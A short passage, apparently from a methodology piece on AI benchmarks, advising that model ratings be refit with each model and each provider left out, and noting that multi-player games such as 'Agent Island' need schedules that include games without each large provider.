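Finally, the publisher should refit the ratings with each model removed in turn, and then with each provider removed. If the order of the remaining models changes, it depended on which other models were in the pool. In games with more than two players, the publisher has to leave out every game the removed model played, not just that model's own results, because its votes and contributions affected everyone else's. This can exclude most of the data. If *Agent Island* had filled its seats at random from the 49 models, only about 15% of its games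 would have had no OpenAI player. Benchmark designers who want to make this check therefore have to schedule enough games without each large provider from the start.
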